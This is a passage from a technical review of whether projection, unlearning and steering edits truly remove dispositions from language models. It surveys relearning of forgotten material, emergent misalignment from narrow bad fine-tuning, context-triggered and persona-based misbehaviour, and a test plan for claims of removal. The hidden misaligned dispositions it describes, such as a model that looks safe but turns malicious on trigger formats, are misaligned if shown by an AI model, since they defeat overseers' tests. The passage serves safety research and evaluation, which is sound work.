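All three kinds of network could relearn the clause, so recovery alone is not very informative. But the first two kinds recovered it faster, and often without seeing any examples of it. Unlearning had hardly changed their weights, and retraining mostly moved them along the same line as the original edit. Kodama and colleagues take this as evidence that retraining reverses the edit rather than shifting the weights at random.

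The distilled network is an imperfect control because it failed to learn the clause even from data that included it with the others. Its weights may have settled into a form with little capacity for another clause. A network that had never been trained on the clause might learn it faster, which would make the gap of 7 to 17 smaller.

### Which data bring the material back

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) ran relearning tests on full-sized language models. They retrained the models on the forgotten data, other data from the same domain, or unrelated text, each time using as much data as had been forgotten. The forgotten data restored performance fastest. With one of the six main unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten texts fell from 78.9% to between 66.2% and 71.0%, depending on the learning rate, and one pass over those texts brought it back to about 77%.

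This test can overstate recovery, because the retraining teaches the model the forgotten material again. A model that had never seen the texts would also improve, and the accuracy figures don't show by how much. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes a stricter test, which retrains the model on part of the forgotten set and tests it on the rest. After unlearning with the paper's proposed method, a model regained little beyond the part it was retrained on, so forgetting can sometimes withstand at least this kind of retraining.

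Results for harmless data are mixed. *BLUR* (2025) reports that all the harmless datasets in its benchmark reversed unlearning to some extent, and that those with more overlap with the forgotten material reversed it more. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that a small number of relevant samples restored hazardous knowledge completely, while irrelevant samples did not restore it. Samples could be relevant even if they covered a different subject, since fine-tuning on the biology material also restored knowledge about cyberattacks, and vice versa. Unlearning presumably suppressed both through something they shared.

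Relearning also recovers knowledge that other attacks do not. Xu and colleagues found that hostile prompts, worked examples and rounding the weights to lower precision all failed on models whose general performance had collapsed, while brief fine-tuning restored many of them. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang (2026) used no retraining and instead amplified class-specific features inside image classifiers after 12 kinds of unlearning. Most of the classifiers recovered much of what they had supposedly forgotten. This method requires the experimenter to know which features to amplify, whereas fine-tuning does not.

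### Relearning after a projection

One of these studies, *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026), includes a projection edit. The researchers erased 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter and the Second World War, and then fine-tuned the models on a few paragraphs about each one. Their own method projects directions related to the concept out of the feedforward weights at several layers and subtracts concept-related components from the input embeddings of a small number of tokens. They compared it with RMU, which pushes the internal vectors for a concept towards random ones, and CRISP, which fine-tunes the model to suppress selected features. The table shows accuracy on four-way multiple-choice questions for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 84.4% before any edit.

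| Method | After erasure | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| RMU and embedding edit | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP and embedding edit | 26.9% | 52% |
| Projection and embedding edit | 29.1% | 35% |

RMU looked best before relearning but lost nearly all of its advantage afterwards. The projection combined with the embedding edit lost only about six points. This is the best evidence here that a projection can have a more lasting effect than a change in outputs, if it covers the places where the model stores the concept.

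General damage can't easily explain the difference. The projected model's accuracy on neighbouring topics fell from 92.4% to 76.4%, but CRISP did about the same damage and the concept it targeted came back. Still, Suslik and colleagues did not test a model that had never learned the concept, so we can't tell whether such a model would also score 35% after being given the same paragraphs.

They left the output matrix unchanged because even small changes to it badly degraded the generated text in early experiments. Their edit is therefore nearly the opposite of an output-space edit. Xu and colleagues warn that small changes near the logits can distort a model's test scores while leaving its internal features intact.

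Simple algebra suggests that such a change could also be easy to reverse. Suppose a developer has projected u out of the output table and then trains the model, table included, on a strict decision about parking. Let h be the final residual vector at a point where the next word is a severe one, and let p be the probability the edited model gives that word. Leaving out the normalisation, one step of ordinary training adds η(1 − p)h to the word's output vector, where η is the learning rate. In another case, with final vector k, the word's score then rises by

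η(1 − p)(h·k) = η(1 − p)[(h·u)(k·u) + the rest],

where "the rest" is the dot product of the parts of h and k outside u. The edit emptied the table of u, but the earlier layers still compute h·u and k·u. If both cases made the original model lean towards harshness, both numbers are large, and a lesson about parking immediately raises the score of the severe word for shoplifters too. In a model with no such lean, the first term is small, and the lesson carries over only as far as the two cases are otherwise alike. If the training leaves the output table frozen, this route stays closed and harshness has to return along other directions.

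### Dispositions that return in familiar contexts

A disposition can also come back without retraining if a prompt resembles the data that created it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models with emergent misalignment. These models have been fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without saying so, and tend to behave badly on unrelated subjects too, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice.

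The experiment closest to suppression began with GPT-4o models that had learned to write insecure code. Further training on 10,000 harmless conversations almost eliminated their misaligned answers to ordinary questions. The researchers then told the models to write each answer inside a Python string, which made the questions look more like the coding data. The rate of misaligned answers rose to 0.41%, about ten times the rate without that instruction, while an unmodified GPT-4o gave none. Three models answered eight questions 100 times each, so the increased rate represents only about ten of 2,400 answers, and most of the behaviour did not return.

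The effect was much larger when the insecure code and harmless conversations were mixed from the start. With 20% insecure code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned under the Python instruction and fewer than 0.4% without it. In a similar experiment, a model was trained on poisonous recipes for fish and safe recipes for everything else. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, but it answered normally when the user was bored on a road trip. These models seem to have learned a conditional disposition that ordinary questions didn't trigger. They had probably never acquired a general one that the harmless data could suppress.

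A third method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem appropriate, in the hope that the model won't show it when the instruction is absent. Dubiński and colleagues used the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" while training GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography. Models trained without the instruction called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when the question included a particular answer format, while most models trained with it rarely or never did. But repeating the instruction after training raised the rate to nearly 100%, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often triggered the persona. Results varied widely between training runs, and with a different inoculation prompt, a much narrower range of prompts triggered the persona.

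None of these methods is a projection, but a projection can leave the same kind of gap if its direction is derived from everyday questions and is barely present in contexts that resemble the original training data. If the harsh model learned to be harsh from court transcripts, a developer should test it on prompts in that format, even if they don't expect any user to write one.

### Facts and dispositions may return differently

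Most relearning tests concern facts, and values may not behave the same way. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) shows that fine-tuning can change a model's answers more than its underlying knowledge. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to harmless questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. Afterwards, the model gave wrong answers when responding in its own words, but it still assigned more probability to the right answers in multiple-choice questions.

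It had also changed the model's behaviour on other subjects. As the training answers in mathematics became more blatantly wrong, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. In a second experiment, the researchers taught models one false fact at a time. Across 12 facts, misalignment was higher the more strongly a probe indicated that the model still represented the true version (r = 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another). Presenting the falsehood as part of a coherent story usually led to less misalignment than instructing the model to assert it. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the leftover belief causes the misalignment, but they give developers a reason not to assume that leftover knowledge is always harmless.

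It is fairly easy to test whether a model has kept a fact it seemed to have forgotten. If it gives the right date for an obscure battle after training on cookery, the date must have been in its weights, barring a lucky guess. A value is harder to test for because it contains much less specific information. Any capable model already has a concept of harsh punishment, so learning to favour it may only require a new link between that concept and the model's choices. Emergent misalignment suggests that narrow training can create such links quickly and broadly, even in models that had not shown the behaviour before.

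A fast return is therefore weaker evidence of a hidden disposition than of a hidden fact. Training on fifty strict decisions about parking might lead even a model that was never harsh to recommend jail for shoplifters. A developer can rule that out only by training such a model on the same decisions.

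## Does it matter whether the projection is applied during or after training?

Most of the edits described so far act on a finished model. A developer can also apply a projection during training and switch it off before anyone uses the model. The most detailed comparison of the two methods comes from research on emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow from narrow bad training. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found that projecting out a small subspace throughout training completely prevented emergent misalignment, while applying the same projection to a finished model removed only about a third of it.

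### Emergent misalignment and persona directions

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with hidden security flaws. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf notes that Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on 48 preregistered questions.

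One explanation is that the model already represents different kinds of speaker, and bad training data moves it towards a malicious one. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a direction in GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Adding it made the ordinary model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in models fine-tuned on bad advice. A "bad boy" persona also appeared in the written reasoning of some models they trained to give wrong answers.

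Nobody asks these models to be malicious, and the malice appears across many subjects, so it comes close to a value disposition. It is also convenient to study, because experimenters know which training produced it and can compare the model with the original.

### A subspace found before any bad training

Nadaf studied one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and looked for a persona subspace before training the model on anything bad. The model answered 12 questions each on medicine, finance, sport and code. It then processed each answer twice, once after a prompt describing the writer as reckless and harmful, and once after a prompt describing the writer as cautious and helpful. For each prompt, Nadaf averaged the residual vectors over the answer's tokens, then took the difference between the two averages.

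Both passes contain exactly the same answer, so the difference must come from the prompts, not from harsh words in the answers. The subspaces for the four fields had an average overlap of 0.513, where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. Most of this overlap lay outside a similar subspace for writing style.

Nadaf projected out up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30 of a 48-layer model with 5,120-dimensional residual vectors. Nadaf fixed these directions before training any of the models in the comparison.

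### During training and after it

The main experiment fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice. A second model then scored its answers to unrelated questions from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least 50 for coherence.

| Where the projection acted | Misaligned answers without it | With it | With a random subspace |
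|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, throughout training | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Activations of a finished model | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| Weight gradients, throughout training | 26.7% | 26.6% | Not tested |

In the first row, Nadaf applied the projection at every token of every training step and switched it off before testing, so the zero reflects what the weights had learned. The rate was zero across three training runs and 2,100 answers, which were more coherent than those of the ordinary fine-tuned model. It was also zero when the training data was reckless advice about extreme sports. After a second pass through the financial data, the rate was 0.02%, compared with 25.3% without the projection.

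The second row comes from a published model that other researchers had already made misaligned. The fall from 27.9% to 17.7% is a reduction of about 36% (95% interval 17% to 52%). Nadaf suggests that the finished model may also express its misalignment by other routes, or that projecting at run time may be a weaker operation. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

A projection applied during training removes part of the gradient as well as part of the activation, which a later projection can't do. The training signal then can't reach earlier layers through the projected directions, so nothing pushes those layers to write along them. In a finished model, earlier layers have already learned to write along these directions, and other layers may have learned to use what they write.

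The choice of direction matters too. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, edited a finished 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had become misaligned after training on bad medical advice. They computed a direction from that model's own misaligned answers. Projecting it out at a band of layers reduced the misalignment rate from 21.4% to 9.8%, while projecting out a random direction left the rate near 22%. Projecting out the computed direction at every layer reduced the rate to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent.

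They also built a persona direction in the original model, before the training that misaligned it. Adding this direction to the original model made up to 11.5% of its answers misaligned. Projecting it out of the misaligned model didn't help, as 27.3% of answers were still misaligned. Evidently, a trained model doesn't always need a direction that can produce a behaviour in order to show that behaviour. But they applied this projection at the last layer, where it was in effect an output-space edit, so the failure may be due as much to the layer as to the direction.

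### Why filtering the gradients did nothing

Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of the weight gradients (third row of the table). This prevented the matrices that write to the residual stream from learning to write along that subspace, but the model became as misaligned as it did without the projection.

A weight update can move the activations along a direction u without writing along u itself. Suppose layer 10 learns during training to write along an unrelated direction a, and layer 15 already responds to a by writing along u. The residual stream then moves along u, although no weight update points along u. Filtering the gradients doesn't prevent this, but projecting u out of the activations removes the u-component wherever it came from.

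Nadaf also applied the opposite filter, which kept only the part of each update that lay in the subspace. Misalignment fell to 11.5%, and the model also gave reckless financial advice much less often. The gradient experiments trained only two kinds of weight matrix, while the activation experiments trained seven, so each result needs to be compared with its own control.

Nadaf built another subspace from the weight changes of three published misaligned models. About 17% of the squared weight change from an ordinary fine-tune fell in this subspace, roughly a hundred times the share expected by chance. Blocking it throughout training reduced judged misalignment only from 22.6% to 20.9%, but made the model much less inclined to write villains' dialogue or explain malware when asked. Blocking a random subspace of the same size did not have this side effect.

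### The dose test

Nadaf also tried to measure whether an edit to the weights removes a disposition or hides it. The test has four steps:

1. Project the persona subspace out of the matrices that write to the residual stream at layers 18, 24 and 30.
2. Add the main persona direction back into the residual stream at those layers, in rising doses. A dose of 0.15 adds a vector 15% as long as a typical residual vector.
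3. At each dose, compare the log-probabilities of a misaligned and an aligned answer to each of 75 questions. The onset is the first dose at which the misaligned answers gain more than 4 units on average over the same model's starting point, which multiplies their odds by about 55.
4. Repeat the second and third steps on the unedited model and compare the onsets.

Nadaf reasons that if the edit had removed the disposition, it should take a larger dose to bring it back. The onset dose was 0.15 in both models, and the edited model responded about 21% more strongly to each unit of dose. A random direction never reached the threshold. Nadaf also re-extracted the persona subspace from the edited model, and about 97% of it lay within the subspace the edit had cleared.

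This is good evidence that the edit failed, but weaker evidence of a hidden disposition. The edit changed only six of the 96 matrices that write to the residual stream. The other 90 could still write along the persona directions, so it isn't surprising that a new extraction found them again. The injection also bypasses the edited matrices by adding the direction straight to the stream, and the layers that respond to the direction had not changed. We should therefore expect a similar onset even if the edit had completely stopped those six matrices from writing along the subspace.

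Neither model in Nadaf's comparison had been trained on bad advice before the test, so the result shows that the edit did not make a normal model harder to corrupt. To count as removal, an edit only has to make a disposition at least as hard to bring back as it would be to create from scratch. If a *misaligned* model, once edited, needed as much bad-advice training as a normal model to become misaligned again, that would be evidence of removal, but Nadaf's experiment doesn't include that case.

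The onset is also a change in probabilities, which may not show in what the model writes. In a separate experiment, Nadaf injected the same direction into the normal model and had its answers judged. At a dose of 0.15, 0.3% were misaligned. The rate rose to 5.6% at 0.20, 19.8% at 0.25 and 45.4% at 0.30. Fine-tuning had produced a rate of 27.7%. The dose test used steps of 0.075, so it could also have missed a small shift in the onset.

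Two other weight edits also failed. In one, Nadaf subtracted the persona component from the weight changes of three published misaligned models. It made up only about 0.3% of the total change, and subtracting it never reduced broad misalignment more than it reduced the narrow trained behaviour. In the other, Nadaf looked for a direction that carried the model's standing disposition but not its ability to portray bad characters. Removing the resulting direction weakened the ability at least as much as the disposition.

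All three edits used the same basis, directions found in the activations, and applied it unchanged to the output side of the weight matrices. Nadaf therefore limits the conclusion to that basis. Nobody judged the edited models' answers, so these results rest on log-probabilities alone.

Nadaf also reports that misalignment may return in some contexts, similar to the return Dubiński and colleagues found. When the edited model received a prompt that made bad behaviour seem expected, it became more likely to give misaligned answers. According to the main text, the rise passed the onset threshold, but an appendix table lists the threshold as not reached. The result comes from only one dose, zero (no injection), so it seems best not to give it much weight.

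### What the prevention cost

Applying the projection during training also eliminated the behaviour that the training was meant to teach. The rate of reckless financial advice in scored answers to finance questions was 90% without the projection and zero with it. Nadaf had required in advance that this rate stay within five percentage points of the original.

The collapse is partly a result of how the rates were measured. Both come from the same alignment score, so anything that makes all the answers safer will lower both. Reckless financial advice may also be an instance of the broader disposition, in which case no edit could remove one and keep the other. A worse possibility is that the model lost the ability to represent a bad character at all. Nadaf had prompts that could have tested this, such as requests for a villain's dialogue, but did not run them on this model or measure its general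 abilities.

The published tests also don't rule out that the training produced a reckless model that looks safe whenever the projection is off. The later layers never received the persona component during training, so they may have learned to give reckless advice without it. Switching the projection off restores that component. In the original model, it leans towards caution according to Nadaf's measurements, so it could suppress what the later layers learned. Testing the model with the projection left on would show whether this happened, but none of the experiments Nadaf lists does so.

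The random control is also limited because it matched the persona projection in the number of directions removed, but not in how much of the activation they contain. A random subspace of this size contains less than 0.1% of a typical activation's squared length, and the persona subspace contains much more. Some of the difference between 0.0% and 27.5% could therefore come from deleting directions that the model uses heavily for many purposes. Nadaf checked this for one direction that overlaps with the persona subspace, the direction for the model's usual assistant character, and found that the rate stayed at 0.0% when the projection left it alone.

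Projection during training is easier to use for preventing a disposition than for removing one. A developer whose model already recommends jail for shoplifters would have to know which training made it harsh and repeat that training with the projection in place. If the harshness came from pretraining, this would mean training the model from scratch.

### Deleting, adding and subtracting a direction

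Casademunt and colleagues (2025) also edited activations during training, with different results. They introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which projects out selected directions while the model trains on insecure code, but not during testing. According to Drake and Eberstadt, it reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a Mistral model.

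The projection is the same operation as Nadaf's, but the directions come from comparing the original model with one that has already become misaligned, and a person has to choose among them. According to Nadaf, projecting out the leading directions without that choice removed the misalignment but also destroyed the intended skill. Adding 100 harmless examples to the training data worked just as well, so the method is mainly useful when a developer can't change the data.

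Drake and Eberstadt used a single persona direction in a general-purpose 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training on insecure code made 4.75% of its answers misaligned. Projecting out the direction during training reduced this to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% for a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code about as often as it did with the random projection (8.0% compared with 10.4%). Projection during training can therefore preserve the narrow behaviour, at least when that behaviour is a technical skill that has little to do with the persona. However, the misalignment rate was low even without projection, and projection did not eliminate it.

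In the preventative steering of Chen and colleagues (2025), the developer counterintuitively adds the bad persona's direction during training and removes it afterwards. Drake and Eberstadt tried the reverse on models learning from bad medical advice, subtracting a multiple of the persona direction throughout training. In a 7-billion-parameter model, misalignment rose from 24.0% to 51.2% in one training run, and from an average of 24.2% to 49.7% over three. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it rose from 19.2% to 28.4%. Subtracting a random direction instead left misalignment at or below its usual level in both models.

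A toy example shows how the sign of the steering could matter. Suppose a model's component along the persona direction starts at 0, and the model fits the bad training data best when the component is 2. Ordinary training moves it to 2. If the developer adds 2 throughout training, the weights don't have to change, and the component is back at 0 once the steering stops. If the developer subtracts 4, the weights must supply 6 to reach 2, and the component stays at 6 afterwards. A projection sets the component to 0 whatever the weights supply, so training doesn't push the weights to supply a different amount.

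Drake and Eberstadt also think that training compensates for the subtraction, but they attribute the difference between their two results to the data. Insecure code contains no stated harmful intent, so the persona is only a shortcut to learning to write it, and the model can learn another way. Bad medical advice is openly harmful, so the persona is part of what the model has to learn. If they are right, removing a direction can backfire whenever the training data is openly harmful. Nadaf's main result counts against this explanation, because risky financial advice is also openly harmful and the projection still worked.

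Nadaf attributes the difference in results to the use of projection rather than subtraction, citing the experiment in which a projection reduced misalignment in the medical model from 21.4% to 9.8%. But Drake and Eberstadt applied that projection after training and the subtraction during it, so the timing differed as well as the operation. They also updated all of the medical model's weights, whereas Nadaf trained small add-on matrices. Neither study projected the direction out during full training on medical advice, which would be the natural way to separate these explanations.

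Softer constraints during training seem to fail more often than projection. Nadaf cites work by Chen and colleagues in which penalising changes along a trait's direction led the model to represent the trait along other directions. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) penalised features linked to misalignment, but the penalty stopped working during a second pass through the data, where Nadaf's projection still held. A penalty discourages the use of a direction without preventing it, so training may still use that direction or get around the penalty.

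### How robust is emergent misalignment?

All this evidence depends on an effect that doesn't always appear. Nadaf cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), who found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models. Nadaf's own runs on insecure code did not reproduce the original contrast either. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on ordinary insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the same code with the educational framing. In Drake and Eberstadt's 32-billion-parameter model, insecure code caused misalignment in 3.4% of answers when they trained small add-on matrices, but in only 0.3% when they updated all the weights.

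Bad advice produces a stronger and more consistent effect. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four open-weight models from three families on subtly harmful medical, legal and security answers. Every combination of model and subject produced emergent misalignment, at rates from 17% to 35%, while training on harmless answers about the same subjects never produced a rate above 0.42%. They used a single random seed, so the exact rates might differ with another seed.

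They also searched a million web pages for text that strongly activates the persona features and found stories about villains and domination. Training on those pages did not reliably make the models misaligned, but training on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. The form of the data seems to matter as well as its content.

The most direct challenge comes from Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round made the model misaligned, and about 40 safe examples seemed to realign it. The model then resisted the second round of risky training.

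They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, training on risky answers could make the cured model misaligned again, and they write in their summary that the rapid cure largely disappeared. They conclude that misalignment and its repair are highly sensitive to superficial features of the data.

This casts more doubt on the reported repair than on the misalignment itself. Wang and colleagues had also reported that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code, and such a quick repair could depend on similar incidental features of the data. This problem affects Nadaf's comparison less, because the model trained on the same financial answers whether the projection removed the persona subspace or a random one. A difference in answer length could have raised or lowered both rates, but it can't explain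 why one was 0.0% and the other 27.5%.

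## What tests should a claim of removal have to pass?

A developer who calls a disposition removed may mean that the tested outputs no longer show it, that a new classifier can't detect it in the model's activations, that no other path in the model produces it, or that nobody can restore it with little effort. Each claim needs its own tests, and each test needs a control, because almost any edit changes some of a model's answers.

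The plan below assumes the developer has a reference model that never had the disposition but is otherwise as similar as possible to the edited model. A copy saved before the training that created the disposition would work.

| Test | What to run | Control | Counts against removal | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | Long free answers, ratings and choices in settings absent from the fitting data | Unedited model, random edit, reference model | The disposition shows in any of them | Tasks nobody tried |
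| Familiar contexts | Cases in the format of the data that created the disposition | The same cases in a plain format | It shows in the familiar format | Triggers nobody guessed |
| New probes | Linear and nonlinear classifiers trained on the edited vectors | The same probes on the reference model | They predict the old choices better than on the reference | A better probe might succeed |
| Refitted direction | Compute the direction again on the edited model and project it out too | Random edit | The second edit reduces the behaviour further | Mechanisms that no single direction captures |
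| Injection | Add the direction back in rising doses | Reference model, random direction | The behaviour returns at a lower dose than in the reference | Return by other routes |
| Brief fine-tuning | Train on a few examples of the disposition and, separately, on unrelated text | Reference model with the same training | It returns faster or spreads further | Longer or different training |
| Side effects | Neighbouring values, general ability, recognition of the value | Unedited model, random edit | Nothing, but damage shows that the edit removed too much | Abilities nobody tested |

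Many of these tests come from machine unlearning. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) includes prompting in other languages, trying jailbreak prompts, and checking for relearning, latent knowledge and side effects on similar subjects. When the target is a value, the model should still know about it, and the reference model shows what score to expect from that knowledge alone.

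### Answers in new settings

If the direction came from court verdicts, the developer should also test the model on letters to parents, staff appraisals, stories and ratings from 1 to 10. The format of the test matters as much as its subject. Pres, Ruis and colleagues added a direction meant to make Llama 2 accept corrections from its developers, in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024). On a multiple-choice question, the model's answer authorised a change to its tone. When they asked the same question without options, its answer was that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

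Pres and colleagues also recommend looking at token probabilities, because a single answer may not show a near tie. When they steered the model towards short-term rewards, it still wrote that it would take the "latter" option and wait for a better car, but "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 39%. A developer who reads one answer per question could miss a harsh recommendation that was almost as likely as the lenient one.

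A test needs answers long enough for the behaviour to reappear. When Dang and Ngo removed refusal from Gemma-2-9B with their corrected projection, most answers no longer opened with a refusal, but 116 of 240 deflected later, for example by explaining that the request was harmful. A test that scored only the opening words would have counted these as successful removals.

The test set should also include cases in which the old behaviour would be right. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested directions meant to reduce sycophancy on pairs of prompts, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. Steering improved the score when the user was wrong in all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods. In three of them it also lowered the score when the user was right, so the models may simply have become more likely to disagree. Similarly, a test for the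 removal of harshness should include serious offences such as armed robbery, because a model that recommends a warning for every offence has not lost its harshness in any useful sense.

The paired questions that Dubiński and colleagues wrote, such as one about a fishing trip and a matching one about a road trip, are a good template for tests in familiar contexts. The model that misbehaved only on the fishing versions scored as well as the original model on a standard truthfulness test, so that test would have missed the problem. Averages can also hide it, because some questions became less likely to trigger bad answers as the share of bad training data rose. Researchers should therefore report results for each question.

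### Probes and refitted directions

Suppose a new probe can predict from the edited model's vectors whether the unedited model would have chosen prison. Some of its success will come from the details of the offence, which any competent model represents. The developer can measure how much by training the same kind of probe to predict the same choices from the reference model's vectors. If the probe trained on the edited model does much better, that model's vectors probably still contain something specific to the old disposition.

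Refitting the direction on the edited model is a way to find what the first estimate missed. The test is whether projecting out the new direction changes what the model does. Comparing the old and new directions is not enough. If the first edit projects the old direction, u, out of the vectors used for refitting, the new direction has no component along u, whatever remains in the model. The refit will also find some direction even in a model with no harsh disposition if harsh and lenient answers use different words.

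Dang and Ngo tried this on the deflecting answers. They found a second direction that separated deflection from compliance and was nearly orthogonal to the first (cosine 0.02 to 0.20). But projecting out the second direction alone didn't make the model comply more often, and switching between the two directions worked no better than using the first alone.

### Bringing the disposition back

Injection is easy to run but hard to interpret. If a run-time projection acts at every layer, it deletes the injected vector straight away, so the edited model is certain to pass. If the edit is in the weights, the injected vector bypasses the edited matrices, as it did in Nadaf's dose test. In both cases, the result is weak evidence about whether the edit blocks the original route. Injection is more useful for comparing how strongly the later layers of the edited and reference models respond to the direction.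 The doses should be close together, and the developer should measure harshness in written answers as well as in probabilities.

Fine-tuning is a better test of whether the disposition can return, provided the reference model gets the same training. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes this comparison for skills, including an experiment in which gradient ascent made chess models unlearn how to keep the king safe. Training then resumed without the moves from positions in check. Within 12 steps, the models' competence at king safety rose to between 0.81 and 0.91, while the competence of models that had never learned the skill changed by less than 0.03. The data could hardly have taught the skill that quickly, so most of the skill must have survived the unlearning.

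The gap is sometimes less clear. The same researchers tried to remove subject–verb agreement from small models trained on web text, but couldn't lower it to the level of models that had never learned it. Those models then needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as much text to learn agreement as the others needed to recover it. The size of the advantage depended on how far the removal had lowered the skill, so a developer should either start both models at the same level of harshness or account for the difference.

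A model's good behaviour just after an edit doesn't predict how it will do in a relearning test. *UNO* (2025) reports relearning tests that compared unlearned image generators with models retrained without the forgotten images. With handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten class than the retrained model did, but with photographs of faces, every one produced more.

The result of a retraining test also depends on the training data. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) finds that methods which push a model away from its old answers generally resist retraining on the forgotten subject better, while methods that scramble its internal vectors resist training on other subjects better. A developer who tests with only one kind of data might happen to choose the kind their edit can withstand.

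An edited model can stop giving its old answers and still differ from a model that never learned them. When such a reference model exists, the developer can also compare the two models' output probabilities directly. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) does this on TOFU, an unlearning benchmark. Methods that suppress the old answers ended at a distance of 0.7 to 1.2 from the retrained reference model, compared with about 0.1 for methods that try to restore the earlier distribution.

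### Side effects on other values and abilities

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three things that an edit should preserve: fluency and unrelated abilities, behaviours closely related to the target, and those related behaviours when the inputs change. In their study, steering against excessive refusal and against made-up answers largely preserved the first two but consistently failed to preserve the third. For the harsh model, a related behaviour might be firmness about real danger, which the developer should check on both ordinary prompts and unusual or hostile ones.

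The questions for these checks should be separate from those that define the target, a rule that *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) applies to all its ability tests. Otherwise the developer may tune the edit to the questions meant to reveal its side effects.

Testing in several languages can reveal further side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, scored 23 methods on 15 measures in two Gemma models. Stronger steering generally caused larger side effects. In four other languages, the intended effect often survived, but the answers were less fluent and less relevant than in English. No internal steering method expressed the target more strongly than a good prompt without also causing more side effects.

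These experiments add concepts, but a prompt is a sensible baseline for removal too. If putting "recommend the mildest lawful penalty" in the system prompt produces the same answers as the edit, those answers are not evidence that the edit did anything deeper than the prompt. The difference should show when somebody deletes the prompt or trains the model further.

### What a random edit should match

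Matching the *rank* means removing the same number of directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction carries on average 1/4,096 of a vector's squared length, or about 0.024%. If ordinary vectors have a typical cosine of 0.1 with the harshness direction u, projecting out u removes 0.1², or 1%, of their squared length. The random edit removes about 41 times less, so it would probably have little effect.

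The control can move the vectors as far as the real edit does by removing about 41 random directions instead of one, but this spreads the change over directions that the model may hardly use.

A control matched in *use* removes the same number of directions as the real edit and the same share of the squared length of ordinary activations. To build one, the developer can draw random directions from the few dimensions where activations are largest, keep those that carry about 1% of the squared length, and check that they overlap little with u. Nadaf's comparison did not include this control.

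The choice of control can matter a great deal. Luo and colleagues compared a direction meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B with hundreds of random ones. They adjusted the strength of each until it changed the model's next-word probabilities on neutral prompts by the same amount, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is fairer than giving every vector the same length, because vectors of equal length may differ greatly in how much they affect the model.

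At equal KL divergence, ordinary random directions had on average 26.5% of the real direction's effect, and the strongest 5% had at least 56%. When the random directions came from the eight dimensions in which activations varied most, the strongest 5% had at least 91%. The real direction still had a larger effect than all of them, but by a much smaller margin. Some of these random directions overlapped with the real one, which presumably increased their effect.

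A stricter control recomputes the average difference from the same pairs of answers used for the real direction, after randomly choosing which answer in each pair counts as showing the behaviour. Luo and colleagues made 320 directions this way and found that four had more effect than the real one. All four had a cosine above 0.8 with the real direction, so the researchers recommend reporting this cosine for such controls.

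This matters even more for projections, because projecting out v and −v gives the same result. About one in ten of the swapped directions had a cosine with the real one of at least 0.87 in absolute value. By the √(1 − c²) rule, projecting out one of these controls would remove at least half of the gap between the class averages. A developer would therefore learn very little from finding that the real edit did no better than these controls.

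A test that finds nothing also needs a positive control. Luo and colleagues suggest planting a known effect and checking that the test detects it. For the harsh model, the developer could make a deliberately superficial edit, such as a penalty on twenty harsh words, and run the whole test plan on the result. If the superficial edit passes, the plan is too weak.

### Crediting the right part of an edit

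A random edit can't show which part of a compound edit did the work. For that, Razdan and Balamurugan use a matched-component control, which drops only the part credited with the effect and keeps everything else. They tested an edit with three parts: a centre m, which is the average vector of answers that show a trait; a filter matrix C, which shrinks the directions in which those answers vary most; and a gain of 2, which doubles every deviation from the centre:

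F(h) = m + 2(I − C)(h − m).

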